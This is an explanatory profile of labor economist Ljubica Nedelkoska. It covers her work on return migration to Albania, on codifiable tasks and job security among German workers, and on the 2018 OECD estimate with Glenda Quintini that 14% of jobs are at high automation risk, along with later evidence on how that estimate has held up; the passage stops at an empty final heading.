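# Ljubica Nedelkoska: a labor economist's work on skills, job loss and automation

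## Who is Ljubica Nedelkoska, and where has she worked?

Ljubica Nedelkoska is a labor economist at the Complexity Science Hub, a research center in Vienna. Her best-known work is a 2018 study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which she and Glenda Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk of automation. High risk means that known technology could probably do the job, not that the job is forecast to disappear. Most of her research is on the broader question of how the skills of a whole economy change.

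### From Jena to Harvard to Vienna

Nedelkoska earned a master's degree in public administration at Appalachian State University in North Carolina before she turned to economics. She did her doctorate, in the economics of innovation, in a joint program of the University of Jena and the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Germany. She received it in 2010, according to her Complexity Science Hub profile. Her dissertation led her toward studying automation. She then held postdoctoral posts at Zeppelin University, also in Germany, and at Jena, where she coordinated a research group on the economics of innovation.

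She joined Harvard's Growth Lab as a visiting scholar in 2012 and became a research fellow in 2013, according to the lab's profile, *Ljubica Nedelkoska*. The Hub lists her as a senior research fellow at Harvard from 2017 to 2025, but the Growth Lab still gives her that title in the present tense, and its staff listing included her as late as August 2026. The Hub is probably right about the end date, because its entry has been revised since July 2024, when it still described the Harvard post as current, while the lab's profile has no publication later than 2020. The 2017 start date is less certain, because the Growth Lab calls her simply a "Research Fellow" in *Economic Growth and Institutional Strengthening in Albania*, when it announces a podcast about a paper she published in 2018.

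She joined the Hub in June 2021, so for about four years she held positions on both sides of the Atlantic. She is also a visiting professor at Central European University, a private university based in Vienna since 2019. There she co-directs the Growth CoLab with Frank Neffke, her coauthor in research on workers who lose their jobs. The Hub, the Growth Lab and the university launched the CoLab in September 2024, and the university's public policy department hosts it. At the launch, Nedelkoska told the Growth Lab (2024) that one aim was to let students learn economic policy by working on actual projects. In 2025, European Forum Alpbach's speaker note, *Ljubica Nedelkoska*, still listed her as teaching at the university and co-directing the CoLab.

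Her two main employers approach economics differently. The Growth Lab, led by Ricardo Hausmann, dates from 2006 and is part of the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. Its staff study why some economies grow and others stall, and work directly with governments. The Growth Lab likens itself to a teaching hospital, which both treats patients and advances medicine. One of its standard methods, growth diagnostics, is to find the constraint that most holds an economy back and design policy to loosen or get around it. The Hub, founded in 2015, has more than 70 researchers. Many of them are not economists, and they apply physics, mathematics and computer models to large data sets on subjects such as health care and supply chains.

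### Skills, tasks and economic complexity

Human capital is the knowledge, skills and abilities that make a worker productive. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers often use a person's education or occupation as a proxy. Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) argue in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* that we can learn little from these proxies about how a worker's skills fit together.

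Occupation is also a coarse measure because jobs within the same occupation can involve different tasks. A task is a unit of work activity, such as checking in a hotel guest. A job is one person's bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. A receptionist at a family inn may also take breakfast orders and deal with the plumber, while a receptionist at an airport hotel may do little except check people in. A self-service kiosk could replace far more of the second job than of the first.

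Economic complexity is an approach that infers an economy's capabilities from the variety and rarity of what it produces. White and Cheston (2024), in *Digging into Data*, a Growth Lab presentation for the National Press Foundation, compare capabilities to letters and products to the words they can spell. One letter makes one word, and three letters (A, C and T) make four ("a", "at", "act" and "cat"). A fourth letter brings the total to nine, and ten letters make 595. The number of possible products therefore grows much faster than the number of capabilities, and a country with few capabilities gains little from adding one more.

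Economists can't see the letters, so they infer them from the words, using sources such as trade statistics. A country that exports only T-shirts, which nearly every country can make, probably has few letters. A country that exports T-shirts, car engines and medical scanners probably has many, and the scanners are the strongest evidence because so few other countries make them. Variety has to count as well as rarity, because a country may export diamonds only because it has deposits of them.

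Many of the letters are in people's heads and hands. White and Cheston define knowhow as the ability to perform a task, and note that someone with a toothache looks for a dentist. Modern economies divide knowledge among people, and many of their products require teams whose members each know something different.

According to the Growth Lab's summary, Nedelkoska wants to understand how economies change their "skill portfolios" through learning on the job, interacting with technologies, and formal education and training, and how those changes affect productivity. A country can gain a skill it lacks when its workers learn it at home, or when they learn it abroad and bring it back. The second possibility is why a labor economist interested in machines has spent so much of her time studying migrants.

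### What happened when Albanians came home

Her main study of migration is *Welcome home in a crisis* (Hausmann and Nedelkoska, 2018), published in the *European Economic Review*. The two first described the design and estimates at length in a 2017 working paper of the same title.

About 600,000 Albanians lived in Greece before the Greek debt crisis of 2009, equal to more than a fifth of Albania's population. In 2008 their unemployment rate was about 6%, the same as for Greeks. By 2013 it had reached 40%, against 27% for Greek nationals, and Albanians went home in large numbers. Their return added almost 65,000 people to Albania's labor force between 2011 and 2014, an increase of about 5%.

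In a simple model of supply and demand, returning migrants lower the wages of Albanians who never left, at least until new investment arrives, because more workers compete for the same jobs. Hausmann and Nedelkoska doubted the model's assumption that returnees and stayers are interchangeable. Greece was far richer and its farms and hotels were more advanced, so a person who had worked there might have skills that a neighbor at home lacked. Those skills might complement the neighbor's, as when a returnee who knows how to run a greenhouse hires the neighbor to work in it. The returnee might also bring ideas that spread. Hausmann and Nedelkoska borrow an example from the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer, in which a carpenter can work on only one house at a time, but Pythagoras's theorem makes every carpenter who learns it more productive.

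To find out, they used Albania's labor force survey, whose interviewers return to the same household for five consecutive quarters. They related the wages of people who had never worked abroad to the share of returnees around them. Stripped down, the equation is

ln(*w*) = α + β*R* + controls

where *w* is a person's hourly wage and *R* is the share of returnees in the working-age population of that person's district. The coefficient β gives roughly the percentage change in wages when *R* rises by one percentage point. The controls include education, experience and the calendar quarter.

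Returnees may choose districts that are already doing well, in which case wages would be higher where returnees are numerous even if the returnees had no effect on them. But about 80% of returnees lived in the district of their birth, and people do not choose where they are born. So Hausmann and Nedelkoska predicted each district's share of returnees from the number born there and from its distance to the Greek border, then related wages to the predicted share. They also found that districts with many native-born returnees had not started out richer or poorer in 2011. This check covers only the level of wages and employment, so it cannot exclude that some districts were about to grow faster.

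One additional percentage point of returnees was associated with 2 to 2.5% higher wages for low-skilled stayers (those with no more than a general secondary education), but had no significant effect on the wages of stayers with vocational training or a degree. It also raised both groups' chances of becoming employed by about 0.6%, with much of the gain in commercial farming. The textbook prediction held only for formal jobs outside the household, where low-skilled stayers had a small loss.

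Returnees seem to have created part of this work themselves. About 2% of them employed other people, compared with 0.7% of stayers. Some of the gap arises because most returnees were men of prime working age. But when Hausmann and Nedelkoska compared people of the same sex, education and district, and of similar age, 2.2% of returnees employed others, compared with 1.5% of stayers.

The wage result rests on only 2,316 people with usable wages, out of more than 25,000 stayers in the sample. In the most demanding version of the test, which combines the birthplace prediction with a comparison of each person only with his or her own earlier wage, the effect on low-skilled wages drops to about zero. Hausmann and Nedelkoska answer that this estimate is too imprecise to contradict the others. That seems fair, but it is also too imprecise to support them. The employment result seems more reliable.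 One objection is that stayers looked for work because relatives abroad had stopped sending money, and Hausmann and Nedelkoska accept that this may have played a role. But they argue that a rush of job seekers without new jobs would have pushed wages down, and wages did not fall.

By their own figures, Albania was losing remittances worth about 1.6% of its 2009 GDP each year, more than the gains in wages and employment, which came to between 0.8 and 1.3%. Many returnees would probably have been better off, at least for a while, had Greece stayed prosperous. Nicolás Ajzenman's 2014 report on tomatoes for the Growth Lab's Albania project also found limits to the gains. Former emigrants were behind many of the new greenhouses, and exports were rising, but local markets had begun to fill up and growers were getting some of the lowest prices in Europe. Experience in growing tomatoes had not taught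 them how to sell in foreign markets such as Germany.

### Diasporas, governments and refugees

The return-migration paper grew out of the Growth Lab's work with Albania's government, which ran from fall 2013 to 2020, mostly with money from the Open Society Foundations. The lab's economists advised on public finances and on industries that might export more. They also helped the government court Albanians abroad, an effort that led to a first diaspora summit in Tirana in November 2016.

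In a 2015 report, Nedelkoska and Nicholas Khaw used the 2012 American Community Survey to describe Albanians in the United States. Those who had come after the fall of communism were better educated than other Americans of similar age and background, but earned much less. Nedelkoska and Khaw attributed the lower earnings to being an immigrant rather than to being Albanian. Part of the explanation was that too many of these migrants worked in low-skilled occupations that didn't match their education. For another report that year, Nedelkoska and a coauthor surveyed Albanian-Americans online about how they would like to take part in the development of their home countries. Of the 1,468 people who began the survey, 869 finished it, and the researchers warned that the respondents were people who were enthusiastic about taking part.

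She did similar work elsewhere. In Sri Lanka, the lab's aims came to include "upgrading knowhow for diversification", according to the Growth Lab's *New Pathways to Inclusive Growth in Sri Lanka*. Immigrants can bring knowhow with them, and the lab's *Sri Lanka Growth Diagnostic* lists Nedelkoska as first author of a concept note on immigration and economic transformation. In that note (Growth Lab, 2017), she and her colleagues acknowledge common fears about wages, security and the loss of culture, then discuss labor shortages and how much room Sri Lanka had to change its policy. With Hausmann and Sehar Noor, she also studied why public employees in Albania and Sri Lanka earn more than similar people in private firms. In 2021 she was first author of a report on Colombians abroad, which, according to Harvard DASH's entry *Nedelkoska, Ljubica*, covered 1.7 million people, about a third of the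 estimated diaspora.

In Vienna, her focus has shifted toward people forced to leave their homes. She co-leads the Hub's research group on human migration with Rafael Prieto-Curiel. The CoLab's early projects include one on Ukrainians displaced to Austria and Germany and what they might contribute to Ukraine's future role in European supply chains.

She also co-wrote *Quantifying the stability of refugee populations* (Ali, Dervic and colleagues, 2024) with four others. It uses Austrian administrative records to count every registered change of address among foreign nationals between November 2022 and November 2023. The records covered 1.6 million people, 17% of them refugees. The Complexity Science Hub reported in *Refugees Face Particularly High Housing Instability* (2024) that refugees moved 3.8 times as often as other migrants. Almost 60% of the other migrants kept the same address all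 year, compared with 33% of the refugees.

Nationality alone doesn't explain the gap, since Syrians with refugee status moved about twice as often as Syrians without it. Ola Ali, the first author, suspects that legal status matters because it affects many other parts of a newcomer's life. The authors treat frequent moves as a sign of instability, which seems reasonable for people who move repeatedly within one district but is less clear for a single move. An address register doesn't record why people move, so a family that has found a decent apartment counts the same as one that has lost its lease.

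## How did she come to study automation?

Nedelkoska was studying automation by 2010, three years before Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford published the forecast that made it a public subject. She came to it from the economics of innovation, the field of her doctorate. Economists in that field were arguing about tacit knowledge, which people can use but not fully put into words, and about what happens to workers once someone writes their knowledge down. Nedelkoska complained that the debate had little evidence beyond scattered case studies, whose findings differed. In Italian factories, machines had taken over tacit work as well as codified work, while American bank tellers who lost tasks to cash machines had picked up some new tasks that were just as routine.

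Her dissertation, *Human capital in transition* (2010), collects five papers on changing skill requirements and skill transferability. Skill requirements change when an occupation comes to need different abilities, as when a machinist has to learn to program. Skill transferability is how useful a worker's skills remain in another occupation, and she, Frank Neffke and others later found ways to measure it. Transferability matters when requirements change, because a typesetter whose craft disappears is in much less trouble if another trade needs most of his skills.

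### Codifiable tasks

A task is codifiable if someone can write it down as explicit rules, and so in principle hand it to a machine. *Occupations at Risk* (Nedelkoska 2010) takes its example from a 1940 manual on time and motion study, which divides the machining of metal on a lathe into 183 steps. In the first, the worker has 0.0049 hours, or about 18 seconds, to pick up the part and move it to the machine. The instruction doesn't specify every movement of the arm, but the time limit leaves few ways to do it, so any two workers will do roughly the same thing.

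Her contrasting example is the decision to fire someone. A manager considers the employee's performance and his own ideas about acceptable behavior and obedience, and is sometimes swayed by the employee's race or family background. The decision is also hard to check, because an inspector can't measure whether it was right the way he can measure whether a hundred copper rings are 25 millimeters across.

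The theory she tested comes from a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers are good at following programmed rules, so they replace people in tasks that follow such rules, which the economists call routine, and complement people in other tasks. As computers get cheaper, the wage for routine tasks falls too, because an employer can get the same work from a computer or a person. Cheaper routine work also makes non-routine work more valuable. For example, an engineer who no longer waits days for calculations can try out more designs. Some workers then switch to non-routine tasks, and jobs that specialize in routine ones decline.

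Nedelkoska's idea of a codifiable task is close to their idea of a routine one, but she did not think repetition was essential. Solving a complex mathematical model, for example, follows explicit steps even if a person does it only once. In her account, factories prepared the way for automation long before they had computers, by adopting the methods of the engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke manual work down into prescribed and timed movements. Workers were then following something like a program, which a machine could run instead.

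She saw two complications. A job can survive losing its codifiable tasks if the worker can take on others. And a task that is easy to codify for a machine is also easy to explain to a worker in a country with lower wages, so codified jobs might disappear even without automation.

### What West German workers reported

Her evidence came from the Qualification and Career Survey, which covered German workers in five waves between 1979 and 2006. She measured codifiability by how often workers said their work process was "predefined in every detail", with answers ranging from practically never to practically always. The survey asked separately about repetition and, in all but the last wave, about the tools people used at work, from hammers to computers.

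The measure identifies the factory work that Taylor's followers had timed well. Across 273 occupations in 1979, it correlated at 0.76 with working to an output quota and at 0.72 with working to a time limit. But its correlation with bookkeeping was −0.35, although bookkeeping is among the most rule-bound office work. Nedelkoska acknowledged that she could study only manual tasks, because she didn't think the survey could reliably capture routine mental ones, so her test covered only half of the theory.

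To find out how the amount of codifiable work was changing, she split the change into two sums:

Δ*T* = Σ(Δ*E* × γ) + Σ(*E* × Δγ)

where *T* is the total amount of codifiable work, *E* is an occupation's share of employment, and γ is how much codifiable work people in that occupation do. Turners, who shape metal parts on lathes, contributed to both sums. They shrank from 0.58% of employment in 1979 to 0.50% in 2006 (Δ*E*), and the share of them who did codifiable tasks fell from 47% to 38% (Δγ).

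Across the economy, codifiable work increased slightly until 1992, then declined by 0.24% a year until 1999 and by 0.52% a year until 2006. Nedelkoska gives the decline over the whole period as 0.41% a year, but that is the sum of the yearly rates for the four intervals between surveys, and their average is about 0.1%. More than half of the decline occurred because codified occupations shrank. The last survey dropped "practically always" as an answer to the questions about both codifiable and repetitive work. Repetitive work still increased, so the missing answer may not explain the steep fall in codifiable work at the end.

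In manufacturing, the share of workers using computers rose from 5% in 1979 to 45% in 1999. To see whether computers were responsible for the loss of codifiable tasks, Nedelkoska compared occupations and found that those that took up computers faster also lost more of these tasks. In her most conservative estimate, each additional percentage point of computer use went with a drop of 0.089 percentage points in the share of workers doing such tasks. She calls this economically large, given how fast computers spread. But the whole rise in computer use corresponds to a drop of only about 3.5 points, while 38% of the manufacturing workers in her sample did codifiable tasks frequently, so the effect seems moderate rather than large.

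Oddly, Nedelkoska found no effect for computerized numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal according to a program and are the most direct replacement for a lathe worker. She found none for computers in services either. One possible reason is that the survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed workers whom a machine had replaced altogether.

The survey also asked people how likely they thought they were to be laid off. Among people of similar age, education and industry, each step up the codifiability scale went with 15 to 22% greater odds of reporting a higher risk, depending on the year. Repetition had no consistent relationship with layoff risk, which supports her view that explicit rules matter more. The codifiability result hardly changed when she compared people within the same occupation, which suggests that the risk depends on a person's own job and not just on their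 occupation.

Codifiable tasks were most common in middle-wage occupations, so their decline fits what economists call job polarization, in which employment grows faster at the top and bottom of the wage distribution than in the middle.

Nedelkoska found that computer use was associated with fewer codifiable tasks, and that people with codifiable tasks felt less secure in their jobs. She concluded that automation had made these jobs less secure. Her estimates don't quite show this, because her analysis of layoff risk did not include computers or any other tool.

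### How her conclusion changed

She also released the study in 2010 as a Jena working paper, *Occupations at risk: The task content and job security*. In the abstract she reported that codifiable jobs were less secure at different education levels, in various industries, and both before and after German reunification. She described the results as "in line with" the theory of Autor, Levy and Murnane.

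Nedelkoska (2013) reached a different conclusion in the version she published in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, also titled *Occupations at risk*. Workers in codified occupations were more likely to become unemployed and to change occupation, and those who left such jobs lost wages. But she found "little evidence that code-based technologies were the driving factor".

She had changed her mind before the article came out. A version of the Jena paper with a new subtitle, *The task content and job stability*, has almost the same abstract as the article. This version is dated August 2010, but it is probably a later revision that kept the original date. It also has the same number as the earlier version, so someone who cites "the 2010 paper" could be referring to either conclusion.

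Nedelkoska doesn't give a reason for the change in either abstract, but what she studied partly explains it. In 2010 she relied on workers' own guesses about layoffs. By 2013 she was looking at what had happened to them, which is better evidence that codified work was risky. She was also asking directly whether technology was the cause, which her earlier argument had left out. Most likely she looked for the link and found little sign of it.

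She already had reasons for doubt in August 2010, when she and Simon Wiederhold, a fellow economist at Jena, finished a companion paper, *Technology, outsourcing, and the demand for heterogeneous labor*. They used data on German workplaces and their employees in 12 industries from 2001 to 2005, and scored every occupation on several kinds of task. A machine engineer, for example, is at the 98th percentile for abstract problem-solving and the 9th for routine work, while a plastics processor is at the 21st and the 96th. They estimated how a workplace's demand for each kind of labor varied with its stock of information technology.

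In some industries information technology replaced labor of every kind, in others it complemented labor of every kind, and the effects were small throughout. This does not fit the theory that computers replace codifiable work and complement the rest. But the period studied was short and began long after computers had become common, so the paper provides little evidence about the 1980s and 1990s, when most of the computers arrived. The method also missed any change in tasks within an occupation.

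### Outsourcing and other explanations

The companion paper found more support for outsourcing as an explanation. Outsourcing put codifiable labor at risk in a third of the industries, abstract labor in a quarter, and labor that involves direct contact with customers in only one industry. This fits the economist Alan Blinder's theory that work is hard to move abroad if someone has to deliver it in person. But the data showed only whether a workplace had outsourced a unit, and some of those units may have gone to a nearby company rather than abroad.

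In the version of her 2010 study published by Barcelona's institute of economics, Nedelkoska had been inclined to discount outsourcing. She argued that her result for computers held up when she allowed for a general trend over time. That is a weak test, because a trend common to all occupations can't capture outsourcing that affected sewing-machine operators heavily and toolmakers not at all. Her other argument, that cheap computers make it practical to manage a distant supplier, is better. If she is right, a lathe worker can lose his job because of a computer that can't do his work, and whether we blame the technology is partly a matter of definition.

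There is also some evidence that outsourcing can't explain everything. Baumgarten (2009), in *International Outsourcing, the Nature of Tasks, and Occupational Stability*, followed individual careers in Germany and found that when industries bought more of their materials abroad, workers became only slightly less likely to stay in their occupations. Outsourcing of services was associated with greater stability. The effects varied with the tasks people did, so some workers may have lost more stability than the averages show.

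Later research is mixed on whether technology harms the workers most exposed to it. Seele and Stettes, in *Do the Employees Affected by Digitisation Change Establishments More Frequently*, examined German employment records for 2012 to 2021. Workers in the occupations most affected by digital technology had more stable employment and were less likely to become unemployed, even where machines could easily replace them. But Bachmann, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Technologischer Wandel und Löhne*, found that wage trends in Germany differed widely depending on how much technology had changed an occupation's tasks.

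Nedelkoska's finding that people lost wages when they left codified jobs may not hold for everyone who leaves. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) found that generalists were the most likely to leave routine work, and that their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had never done it. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages fell behind. People who leave because they have good alternatives presumably do better than people who are pushed out.

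### From computers to AI

Nedelkoska has continued to study the changes that computers cause. With Neffke and colleagues at Harvard's Growth Lab, she assembled data on American job tasks and technologies going back to the 1940s. According to the Complexity Science Hub, they found that computerization narrowed the gender pay gap by drawing women into better-paid occupations, but also widened it by raising the returns men got from using computers. Their paper won a prize in 2023 at DRUID, an annual conference on innovation research.

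In *Outrunning the Machines*, a recent Complexity Science Hub essay, she writes that computerization halved clerical work from a peak of 20% of employment. This is in tension with her 2013 conclusion but doesn't contradict it, because much of what her German measure of codifiability missed was clerical work.

In 2010 she thought the automation of manufacturing had probably peaked and expected the next wave in health care, especially care for the elderly. She warned that this would be difficult because caring for people depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The great advances since then have been in mental work instead, and in the essay she says AI can do more complex cognitive tasks than any earlier technology. A machine may be able to learn a task even if nobody can write it down as rules. An article in IAB-Forum, a German labor research magazine, cautions against applying the old theory to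 AI, which is currently best suited to non-routine cognitive tasks.

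## What did the OECD study with Glenda Quintini estimate, and how has it held up?

In 2010 Nedelkoska asked whether a worker's tasks could be written down as rules. In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked instead which human abilities machines would still lack, because machines were beginning to learn tasks from data. They treated work that needed little of those abilities as open to automation, and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

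Three years later, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* that this method assumes machines take over whole occupations rather than single tasks. When they rated individual jobs instead, the average share at high risk across 21 countries was 9%. They didn't expect automation to destroy many jobs, but they thought low-qualified workers would bear most of the burden of adjusting to it.

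In *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, an OECD economist who works on skills and adult learning, combined methods from both sides of this dispute. Like Arntz and her colleagues, they rated individual jobs. But they wanted to stay closer to the judgments of Frey and Osborne's experts, so they used finer occupation codes and tried to measure the same bottlenecks, the human abilities that the experts thought would be hard to automate.

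### From 70 occupations to millions of jobs

Frey and Osborne had started by asking machine-learning researchers at a meeting in Oxford to read the task descriptions of 70 occupations. The researchers labelled each occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of it, and 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then chose nine bottlenecks to automation. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four are social (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). O*NET, a US government database, describes every occupation in these terms. Frey and Osborne related these descriptions to the researchers' labels to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data.

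Nedelkoska and Quintini kept the experts' labels but replaced O*NET, which describes a typical member of each occupation, with PIAAC. PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, tests individual adults and asks them what they do at work.

They fitted their model to the Canadian sample. Quintini (2019) explains in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, a talk with the same title as the paper, that they did so because the Canadian data have four-digit occupation codes, which are detailed enough to identify the occupations the experts had labelled. Canada also had the largest sample, with more than 26,000 people, compared with about 9,500 in Poland, the next largest.

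The two then chose ten PIAAC questions to stand in for the bottlenecks. One asks how often a person uses skill or accuracy with the hands or fingers, and two ask about solving problems. The other seven are about dealing with people: teaching, advising, planning their work, sharing information, negotiating, influencing and selling. People answer on a five-point scale that runs from never to every day. A logistic model turns the answers into a probability:

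*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + β₁₀*x*₁₀

Here *P* is the automation risk of one person's job, each *x* is an answer, and each β is the weight of that answer. Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated the weights from 4,656 Canadians in occupations the experts had labelled, then applied them to every worker in the 32 countries.

Maria and Tom are two invented stock clerks. Maria checks deliveries against orders all day, and her answers give her a risk of 75%. Tom's answers are the same, except that he plans other people's work every day and Maria never does. In a Delft master's thesis, *Who is at risk of automation?*, Temizel (2020) reworked the study with data from other countries and estimated a weight of −0.31 for each step on the planning scale. Going from never to every day is four steps, which lowers *z* from 1.10 to −0.16, so Tom's risk is 46%. If he also trains new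 staff every day, it falls to 32%. Frey and Osborne would have given Maria and Tom the same risk because they are both stock clerks.

Some of the weights are odd. Frey and Osborne chose dexterity as a bottleneck because machines lack it, yet skilled use of the hands raises the estimated risk in Temizel's model and, by her account, also in the original one. The PIAAC question on dexterity is probably too broad, since a watchmaker and a careful packer of boxes can both answer "every day". Sharing information with colleagues and selling also raise the risk. A job therefore looks safe in this model mainly if the worker plans, teaches, advises or influences others.

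### One job in seven, or nearly half

Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs had an automation risk above 70%. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) equates this to more than 66 million workers. Another 32% of jobs had a risk between 50% and 70%, and they expected many of these to change substantially. The median job had a risk of 48%. They estimated that 10% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

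Readers could find either comfort or alarm in these results. IZA World of Labor, a site that summarizes labor research, reported that fewer people than previously thought were likely to lose their jobs. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* combined the two groups to get 210 million jobs at risk. The total is correct, but it combines jobs that machines could probably do with jobs that might only change. Frenette and Frank (2020), in *Automation and Job Transformation in Canada*, later wrote of "automation-related job transformation", which better describes what a worker with a 55% risk might face.

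About 33% of jobs in Slovakia were at high risk of automation, compared with 6% in Norway, according to bne IntelliNews' *Slovak workers most likely to be replaced by robots, says OECD study*. Risks were generally lower in the Nordic and English-speaking countries and the Netherlands than in eastern and southern Europe, Germany, Chile and Japan.

When Quintini compared the other countries with Canada, the mix of industries accounted for only about 30% of the differences in automation risk. The other 70% arose because people in the same industry did different tasks. A Norwegian factory worker may plan and advise more than a Slovak one, which would make the Norwegian's job look safer even if both factories make the same product. Slovakia's large car industry, which ANSA's *Labour* (2018) mentioned in its report on the study, may therefore be only part of the explanation.

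Automation risk fell steadily as wages rose. According to the OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018), a 10% higher risk was associated with 4.3% lower hourly earnings on average. Risk also fell with education. Nedelkoska had found a different pattern in West Germany, where codifiable tasks were most common in the middle of the wage distribution. Quintini saw no sign of a higher risk for middle-skilled workers, or of a rising risk at the top.

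The risk of automation was highest for the young and lowest for people in their early thirties, with older workers in between. Many teenagers work in shops and kitchens, where they rarely plan or negotiate anything. Quintini warned that student jobs and entry positions might disappear. Their loss could matter beyond the wages, because such jobs are often a person's first experience of work.

These averages are a poor guide to any one person's risk. Temizel quotes Nedelkoska and Quintini as calling the explanatory power of their analysis of workers' characteristics "astonishingly low". Education, age, sex, tested numeracy and country together accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in risk.

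### Who gets trained

The workers most at risk from automation, and so most likely to need new skills, were getting the least training. Quintini reported that workers in fully automatable jobs got about a quarter as much job-related training as others, and about a third as much on-the-job training. Temizel gives the study's figures as 25 hours of training a year for workers at the highest risk and 59 for those at the lowest.

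Employers have a reason to behave this way. A company that expects to replace a packer with a machine gains little from training him, while a company whose engineers will use the machine gains a lot from training them. The packer could pay for a course himself, but he is probably among the lower-paid workers.

Nedelkoska and Quintini also used a German survey that asked people about successive courses they took and the work they did afterward. By the second course, people had moved toward tasks that needed more creativity and social skill, and their automation risk had dropped. This is encouraging, but people who sign up for several courses are probably more ambitious than those who take none, and some of them would have changed their work without the courses.

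### How solid is the 14%?

Temizel complains that Nedelkoska and Quintini did not discuss how well their model performed or show that Canada was the best country to fit it on. The first complaint is too strong, because Temizel also lists a performance score of 0.74 and credits it to their study. The score means that, given one worker from an occupation labelled automatable and one from an occupation labelled safe, the model ranks the pair correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The second complaint is fairer, although Temizel treats sample size as their only reason for choosing Canada, when the occupation codes were another.

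In the thesis, Temizel used an official table to match the American and international occupation codes, added questions on giving presentations and cooperating, and fitted the model on Britain, New Zealand and Poland. With these changes together, the score rose to 0.80. Temizel had picked that combination of countries partly for its high score, so the improvement is likely somewhat overstated. The estimated share of jobs at high risk was again 14%.

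Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, also reached about 14%, using a different survey of about 49,000 employees in 28 countries. So the estimate doesn't depend much on which survey or country is used. But all three studies rely on the same 70 labels from researchers at Oxford. If those researchers were wrong about accountants or truck drivers, Temizel and Pouliakas repeated the mistake, and we can't detect it by comparing their results.

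The model's modest performance may also have lowered the headline number. When people's answers predict the labels only loosely, a logistic model gives most people a probability near the middle and few a probability above 70%. The median of 48% is consistent with this. Some of the drop from 47% to 14% may come from an imprecise survey rather than from real differences between jobs like Maria's and Tom's. Better questions might put more jobs above 70%, and more well below it, without any change in technology.

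Quintini warned of a possible overestimate of risk "at low end". PIAAC has no questions about caring for others or working in cramped spaces. A nursing assistant calming a confused patient and a plumber working under a sink are both doing tasks that involve one of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks to automation, but the model can't count them. Many of the jobs it misjudges in this way are low-paid, so risk probably declined less steeply with wages than reported.

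The study also measured only what machines could do. The OECD's *Ensuring good jobs for all* notes a large gap between what is technically possible and what companies automate, since wages, regulation and customers' preferences all matter. But it also gives a period of 10 to 20 years for the 14%, which makes the number sound more like a forecast than it is.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

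Most of the PIAAC data date from 2012, so by the end of the decade economists could compare the estimates with what had happened to jobs. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez did this for the OECD, using 38 occupations in 21 countries. According to the OECD's summary of the results, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), employment grew between 2012 and 2019 by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. The OECD calls the estimates good predictors of employment growth.

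The risk estimates were good predictors on average, but some occupations did not fit the pattern. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the 70% line, yet they had the second-fastest growth, behind only information technology professionals. Assemblers, who ranked third for risk, also grew faster than average. The steepest fall, 13.5%, was among a group of clerical workers whose risk was near the middle of the list. The averages also weight all occupations equally, regardless of size.

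Automation may not be the reason risky occupations grew more slowly. Over the same period, the share of working-age people with little education fell by 4 percentage points. The OECD uses this fall to explain why the employment rate of low-educated people did no worse than that of others. It may also explain part of the slow growth, because employers had fewer people to hire for risky jobs.

By 2019, low-educated workers were more concentrated in the occupations with the highest automation risk than they had been in 2012. Jobs in risky occupations also became less stable. After allowing for age, the time people had spent with their employer fell by about a month over the seven years for every 10 points of higher risk. The effect was larger for older workers.

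Countries with a higher average risk of automation did not have slower employment growth. The OECD suggests that automation raised productivity and lowered prices, so people bought more and companies hired more. Productivity did grow faster in the higher-risk countries, which is some evidence that automation raised it. But many of those countries were also poorer and may have been catching up for other reasons.

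### Which bottlenecks still hold?

The estimate's main weakness today is its age. In 2022 Quintini and another economist, Julie Lassébie, used newer expert ratings of what machines can do and found that AI and robots could by then take over several high-level cognitive skills. High-skilled occupations were still less at risk, because they also required abilities that remained hard to automate. Even in the most exposed occupations, only 18 to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

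Those ratings came before most people had used a chatbot. AI systems now write, draw, teach and give advice, so originality, the fine arts and any social skill that people can use in writing are much weaker bottlenecks to automation than they were in 2013. Nursing assistants and plumbers have seen less change. PIAAC didn't ask about the abilities that remain the strongest bottlenecks. Repeating the 2018 study with the same questions and weights would probably underestimate the risk of automation for programmers and consultants and overestimate it for nursing assistants.

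It is also doubtful that automation risk still falls so neatly as wages rise. In 2025 Signal49 Research's *Automation Technologies and Canada’s Labour Market* ranked Canadian occupations by their exposure to automation technologies of all kinds. Data scientists came first at 78.9%, just ahead of motor vehicle assemblers and inspectors. Welders and data entry clerks also ranked near the top. Exposure isn't the same as automation risk, since a data scientist may use AI to do more work and earn more. Still, this ranking, with well-paid data scientists next to assembly workers, is very different from the one in 2018.

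AI may already be reducing employment among young programmers. The Insider (2026) reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by close to 20% since late 2022. Information technology professionals had been the fastest-growing occupation in the OECD's follow-up, and one of the safer ones. Quintini's worry about entry positions now seems to apply to graduates as well as to teenagers in kitchen jobs. It is hard to know how much of the decline is due to AI, because technology companies have other reasons to cut staff. Meta, for example, planned to cut about 8,000 jobs partly to pay for its investments in AI, which is different from replacing workers with AI.

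### What Nedelkoska says about AI now

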